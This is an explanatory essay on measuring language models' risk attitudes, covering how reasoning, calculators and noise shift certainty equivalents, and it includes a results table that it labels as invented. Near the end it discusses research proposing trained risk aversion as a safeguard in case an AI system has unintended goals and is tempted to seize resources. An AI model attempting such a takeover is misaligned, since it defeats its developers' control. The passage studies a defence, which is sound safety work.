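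A stable certainty equivalent can hide two changes that cancel out. Reasoning might correct the model's undervaluation of a gamble, which raises the certainty equivalent by one token, but also introduce a worry about ending up with nothing, which lowers it by one token. If the experimenter lets the model write only the calculation, the correction should remain and the worry should have less influence.

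### When a choice shifts

Now suppose the model takes the 8 when it answers directly but usually gambles after reasoning. Reasoning may have corrected its arithmetic, made its choices less random, led it to treat expected value as the right standard, or raised a new consideration, such as that gains and losses even out over many games.

The choice curve helps identify a change in noise. If only noise has decreased, the curve becomes steeper but still crosses 50% at the same sure amount. The changes described by the other explanations can all move that crossing.

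An experimenter can distinguish corrected arithmetic from a change in the model's standard for choosing by making the numbers harder while keeping the risk the same, because only the effect of corrections should grow with the difficulty. The experimenter can also add a sentence saying that the question has a right answer, which could change the standard without correcting the arithmetic.

If the model may write only its calculation, new considerations should have less influence, while corrected arithmetic and a change of standard should have about the same effect as before. This test is less decisive because a model can take something into account without writing it down. If a follow-up prompt states that the game will be played only once, a model that had gambled because results even out over many games should gamble less.

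### Expected value as a prediction about other people

The clearest evidence that reasoning can supply a standard comes from a task in which language models predict people's choices instead of making their own. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems from a large dataset of people's choices between gambles. The models predicted what a participant would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

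The table shows how closely the predictions matched the option with the higher expected value and how closely they matched people's actual choices. Each cell gives the correlation first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.48 → 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
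| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 → 0.57 | 0.38 → 0.46 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the higher expected value, so GPT-4o's predictions after reasoning greatly overestimated how closely people follow expected value. Accurate arithmetic can't explain this error, because it only shows which gamble is worth more on average. Predicting that a person will choose that gamble also requires an assumption about how people choose.

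Reasoning may have improved the arithmetic as well. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of decision making to GPT-4 Turbo's predictions without reasoning. The best account was a mixture, in which the model sometimes used the probabilities as stated and sometimes ignored them. Reasoning could have led it to use the probabilities every time, which would help to explain why its predictions of people also improved slightly. (GPT-4o's low figures without reasoning are partly a matter of sampling, since it gave one answer per problem and the other models gave at least fifteen.)

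It is less clear where the assumption came from. GPT-4o may have treated the question as a mathematics exercise despite the mention of a participant, or it may have learned from human writing to assume that people are rational. Liu and colleagues note that people tend to assume this about each other. In a separate task, which involved inferring someone's preferences from their choices, GPT-4o's answers after reasoning correlated at 0.97 with people's answers.

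GPT-4o's predictions also seem to have depended on whose choices it was predicting. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions followed expected value less closely and were closer to what people had actually chosen. The arithmetic is the same for monkeys and people, so the difference must come from the model's assumptions about the chooser.

These are predictions about others, so they don't measure GPT-4o's own risk attitude. But when Liu and colleagues told it to make the choices itself, as a simulated participant, its choices after reasoning had a 0.90 correlation with expected value. An experimenter could make the same comparison for a model's own choices by presenting identical gambles as choices for the model, for an average person and for someone described as cautious. Any difference between the three would be hard to attribute to arithmetic.

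### Separating noise from curvature

To tell whether a control has changed a model's preference or only its consistency, we can fit two numbers in each condition:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (utility of gamble − utility of sure amount)))

The curvature r determines the two utilities, as in the first section, and k determines how strongly a difference between them affects the choice.

An analyst can compare direct answers with reasoned ones by fitting the formula twice, first letting only k differ between the two conditions, then letting both k and the curvature r differ. If the second fit doesn't predict new answers better than the first, there is no evidence that the curvature changed. The data should include each question in both orders and several different gambles, because a single gamble can't test whether the assumed utility function is right.

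A change in k alone is not a change of preference, because it leaves the model's ranking of the options and its certainty equivalent as they were. But the share of gambles can change a great deal. Take the shallow and steep choice curves from the first section, which both cross at 7.5 tokens, and suppose that reasoning turns the shallow curve into the steep one:

| Sure amounts offered | Gambles before reasoning | Gambles after reasoning |
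|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 and 7 tokens | 67% | 97% |
| 8 and 9 tokens | 38% | 4% |

Reasoning leaves the model's certainty equivalent unchanged but makes its choices more consistent with it. A researcher who offered only the smaller guaranteed amounts would therefore wrongly conclude that reasoning had made the model more willing to take risks, or more cautious if they had offered only the larger ones.

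Models can differ greatly in how consistently they choose. Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion and the scale κ, which plays the role of k, for twelve models in their portfolio task. The risk-aversion estimates ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114, less than a factor of four, while κ ranged from 0.039 to 1.482, a factor of nearly forty.

A higher k can still indicate better arithmetic. If a model sometimes overvalues the gamble and sometimes undervalues it, its errors flatten the curve without moving the crossing much, and correcting them makes the curve steeper. If arithmetic errors are the cause, k should fall in direct answers when the numbers get harder. Other sources of noise, such as a high temperature setting, give no reason to expect this.

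The scale of the utility function also affects the predicted rate of gambling. In the exponential form, 1 − e^(−αx), a higher α means more risk aversion. Suppose k is 100 and the choice is between 8 sure tokens and an even chance of 20 or 5. The formula predicts that a chooser with α = 0.4 gambles about 6% of the time, while a much more risk-averse chooser with α = 1 gambles about 42% of the time. The second rate is higher because the utility function with α = 1 is almost flat at these amounts, so the options have nearly the same expected utility.

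*Risk Aversion Reversals* traces this problem to the shape of the utility function and finds that both the exponential and constant-relative-risk-aversion forms have it under a broad class of noise models. For choices between a gamble and a sure amount, a practical remedy is to measure the difference between the two options in tokens, as the gamble's certainty equivalent minus the sure amount. For a given steepness of the choice curve, k, a more risk-averse chooser then always gambles less often.

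### Two models under every condition

The following results are invented. In the price list, two models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, with 50 runs per amount and a balanced order. As a placebo, one version of the prompt states the gamble's variance, which is 100. Each cell gives the certainty equivalent, followed by k.

| Condition | Model X | Model Y |
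|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.6 (k = 1.0) | 8.0 (k = 1.2) |
| Prompted reasoning | 9.4 (k = 2.5) | 8.1 (k = 3.0) |
| Built-in reasoning | 9.4 (k = 2.8) | 8.0 (k = 3.2) |
| Supplied expected value | 9.4 (k = 2.4) | 7.9 (k = 2.2) |
| Calculator | 9.3 (k = 2.5) | 8.1 (k = 2.9) |
| Direct answer with the variance stated | 7.7 (k = 1.1) | 8.0 (k = 1.2) |

With n runs per amount and steps of one token, the standard error of a certainty equivalent is roughly 1/√(k × n). For Model X's direct answers, this is 1/√50, or about 0.14 tokens. Its rise of 1.8 tokens is more than ten times what repeated sampling alone would be expected to produce. Model Y's readings differ by at most 0.2 tokens, which sampling could easily produce. The formula does not include variation from wording, so the experimenter should also repeat each condition with several versions of the prompt.

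Model X's direct answers imply a risk premium of 2.4 tokens, but at most 0.7 tokens remain when the arithmetic is easier. Most of the apparent risk aversion in the direct answers is therefore not a preference in the sense used here. On this list, a reading of 9.4 is also hard to distinguish from risk neutrality. The placebo makes it unlikely that just any added statistic would have produced the shift.

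We still can't conclude that Model X miscalculated. Halving 20 is easy, and all four of the conditions that raised its certainty equivalent also suggest, more or less strongly, that expected value is the proper standard. A version with harder numbers would help to settle this:

- Easy gamble: a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing.
- Hard gamble: a 17% chance of 18.90 tokens, a 33% chance of 20.57 tokens, otherwise nothing.

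The easy and hard gambles both have an expected value of 10.00 tokens, and their standard deviations are 10.00 and 10.02. If a chooser with the power utility function has a certainty equivalent of 7.6 for the easy gamble, it will also be 7.6 for the hard gamble. The risk is practically identical, but calculating the hard gamble's expected value requires two awkward products and a sum.

If Model X's problem is arithmetic, the gap between its direct and reasoned answers should grow. For instance, its direct reading might fall to 6.3 while its calculator reading stayed at 9.3. The direct reading could also rise if the model overvalued the hard gamble. Or the curve could flatten because the model's errors varied from run to run. If the controls instead work by suggesting a standard, the gap should stay at about 1.8 tokens.

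Another possible explanation for a falling direct reading is that the model avoids gambles with complicated descriptions. The experimenter could check this with a riskless version of the hard gamble, as in the experiments with people. If the model undervalues this version too, it has trouble with the calculation or avoids complicated options in general. Asking it to state the sum would help distinguish these explanations.

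Model Y's certainty equivalent hardly moved from about 8 tokens when it had the correct expected value, so neither an error in computing that value nor a suggestion to use it explains why the model accepts that amount. The higher k shows that reasoning made its choices more consistent. The experimenter would still need the tests for fixed rules, learned answers and misunderstandings before concluding that Model Y has a preference. The balanced order already makes a habit of choosing by position an unlikely cause.

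If all of Model Y's readings for the hard gamble also stayed near 8, we would have better evidence that it values this risk the same way whatever the numbers. If only its direct reading fell, for example to 6.7, Model Y would have both a risk premium of about 2 tokens and a tendency to undervalue gambles it can't easily calculate. The simple rule can't describe such a model because it classifies each choice as either a preference or an error.

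### Testing the controls on models with a known risk attitude

We could also test the controls themselves on models whose risk attitude we already know. Buchanan and Foster did part of this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting its weights through further training, to choose portfolios according to a specified degree of risk aversion. They then estimated β from its choices between portfolios it hadn't seen in training.

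| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report imply intervals that just miss them. These differences are tiny compared with the original model's β of 0.0091, so the method recovers what they trained. Recovery was easier because the estimate assumes the same formula for value that they used in training. The fine-tuned models also gave only single-letter answers, so the exercise validates the estimation method but does not test the effect of reasoning.

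To test the controls, a researcher could train one model to have a certainty equivalent of 8 in the token game, and train a second, risk-neutral model to make a specific error, such as forgetting a gamble's smaller payoff. A good control should leave the first model at 8 and move the second towards expected value. If asking the first model to reason moved it to 9.4, the same request might also shift preferences in other models, and we could no longer take such a shift as evidence of an error.

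Researchers have already trained models to be risk averse for another reason. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose such training as a safeguard in case an AI system turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. A system that is risk averse about resources would tend to prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating over a risky attempt to seize far more. They recommend the exponential utility function and illustrate it with α = 0.01 per dollar. For an even chance of $X or nothing, the certainty equivalent is then:

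C = −100 × ln(0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−X/100))

This gives $9.50 for a prize of $20, about $38 for $100 and about $69 for $1,000. The stakes of the test therefore affect how risk averse a model looks. If a token is worth a dollar, a model trained exactly to this target would look risk neutral on the token price list, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the training had failed or that reasoning had removed its effect. With an even chance of winning $100, the same model should give up about $12 of expected value.

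Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3 8B to be risk averse when the stakes were low and tested whether this carried over to astronomically high stakes. Before training, the model chose a safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. The rate afterwards depended on the training method:

- It was around 70% after the model learned from example answers, with or without some questions in which the best options were tied.
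- It was 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers.
- It was 39% when the researchers steered the model's internal activity directly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned risk aversion can generalise, though not yet reliably enough to serve as a safeguard. They summarise comparisons between training methods, stakes and models, but not between direct and reasoned answers, or between answers with and without a calculator.

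In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character in a short text and trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave like that character. In the text, they specified the exponential utility function with α = 0.01 and told the character to write out its calculations before choosing between gambles.

In the main test, the researchers instructed every model to think briefly, keep its reasoning under 800 tokens, avoid re-checking, and return only the label of its choice. They also turned off built-in reasoning. Because all the models received the same instructions, the test can't show how reasoning affects a trained risk attitude. In a further set of tests, the researchers removed the instructions for most of the models but also changed the questions. Some of those questions required a tool call, but the tool could only record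 the model's decision, not calculate.

Further tests illustrate the problems with interpreting stable choices. Some questions asked the model to divide a budget as it liked instead of choosing from a list of options. Models trained on example answers to the original type of question often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble. Their caution on the original questions evidently didn't reflect a general attitude to risk.

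The other result comes from questions designed to test whether the trained version of Gemma 4 31B had learned the right degree of risk aversion. The model answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. Skipping the calculation may have made it more risk averse than intended. Asking it to calculate on the same questions would test this, and giving it the expected utilities would show whether it could use them.

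Dhoot and colleagues also trained models on risk-neutral and risk-seeking characters for comparison, which would be useful in such a test. If chain-of-thought reasoning or a calculator only improves arithmetic, it should bring each model closer to its own target. If it leads models to treat expected value as the standard, it should pull both the risk-averse and the risk-seeking model towards neutrality.

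A model's risk attitude is only really known for the conditions that its training covered. If a model learned caution through direct answers and loses it when asked to reason, the request may have overridden a preference or exposed a shallow habit. A researcher could reduce this ambiguity by training the model on both direct and reasoned answers, then supplying the expected value or a calculator only during testing.

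### Which condition counts?

The same model may have different certainty equivalents under different controls, even when the controls are well tested. One response is that none of these values is the model's true preference. Direct answers are no exception, since an instruction to reply with one letter is also an intervention, and a model's reasoning may adopt a standard from the prompt. Buchanan and Foster found a similar dependence on context when models answered without reasoning. When they added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other changed, in some models by a large amount, although the models ranked portfolios quite consistently.

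Economists sometimes give more weight to a person's considered choice than to a hasty one, assuming that the person has the same aims in both cases and pursues them better after reflection. We can't assume this of a language model, because reasoning may change its aims as well as how well it pursues them.

The usual reply is to measure the model under the conditions in which people will use it. Buchanan and Foster defend their single-letter answers partly on these grounds. They argue that when a model directly answers an incomplete instruction, the relevant preference is its default before reasoning. They leave open whether this default persists when the model deliberates. By the same argument, a model that normally reasons and runs code before it invests someone's money should be measured while doing both.

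Thornley and MacAskill also don't need an AI system to have a true preference. They accept that its preferences may be messy and depend on context, and ask only for a general tendency to choose modest, likely payments over a small chance of a takeover. But that tendency has to hold in situations that researchers can't safely create. In their example, a system with an α of 0.000001 is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. It would look risk neutral in an ordinary experiment but would be very risk averse when enormous sums were at stake.

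It is hard to test a model under the conditions in which it will be used when those conditions are dangerous, rare or likely to change. It then helps to know why a choice holds or shifts. If Model X undervalues gambles because it can't do the arithmetic unaided, a calculator should help wherever the model uses it. If the model instead adopts whatever standard the prompt suggests, a calculator may make no difference when the prompt emphasises safety.

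If a savings app asks Model X for a one-letter recommendation, the relevant certainty equivalent is the 7.6 from its direct answers, even if miscalculation is the cause, because the customer receives the same cautious recommendation either way. The cause matters to the app's developer, who could fix an arithmetic error with a calculator but, if the caution reflects a risk attitude, would have to ask the customer how much risk to take.
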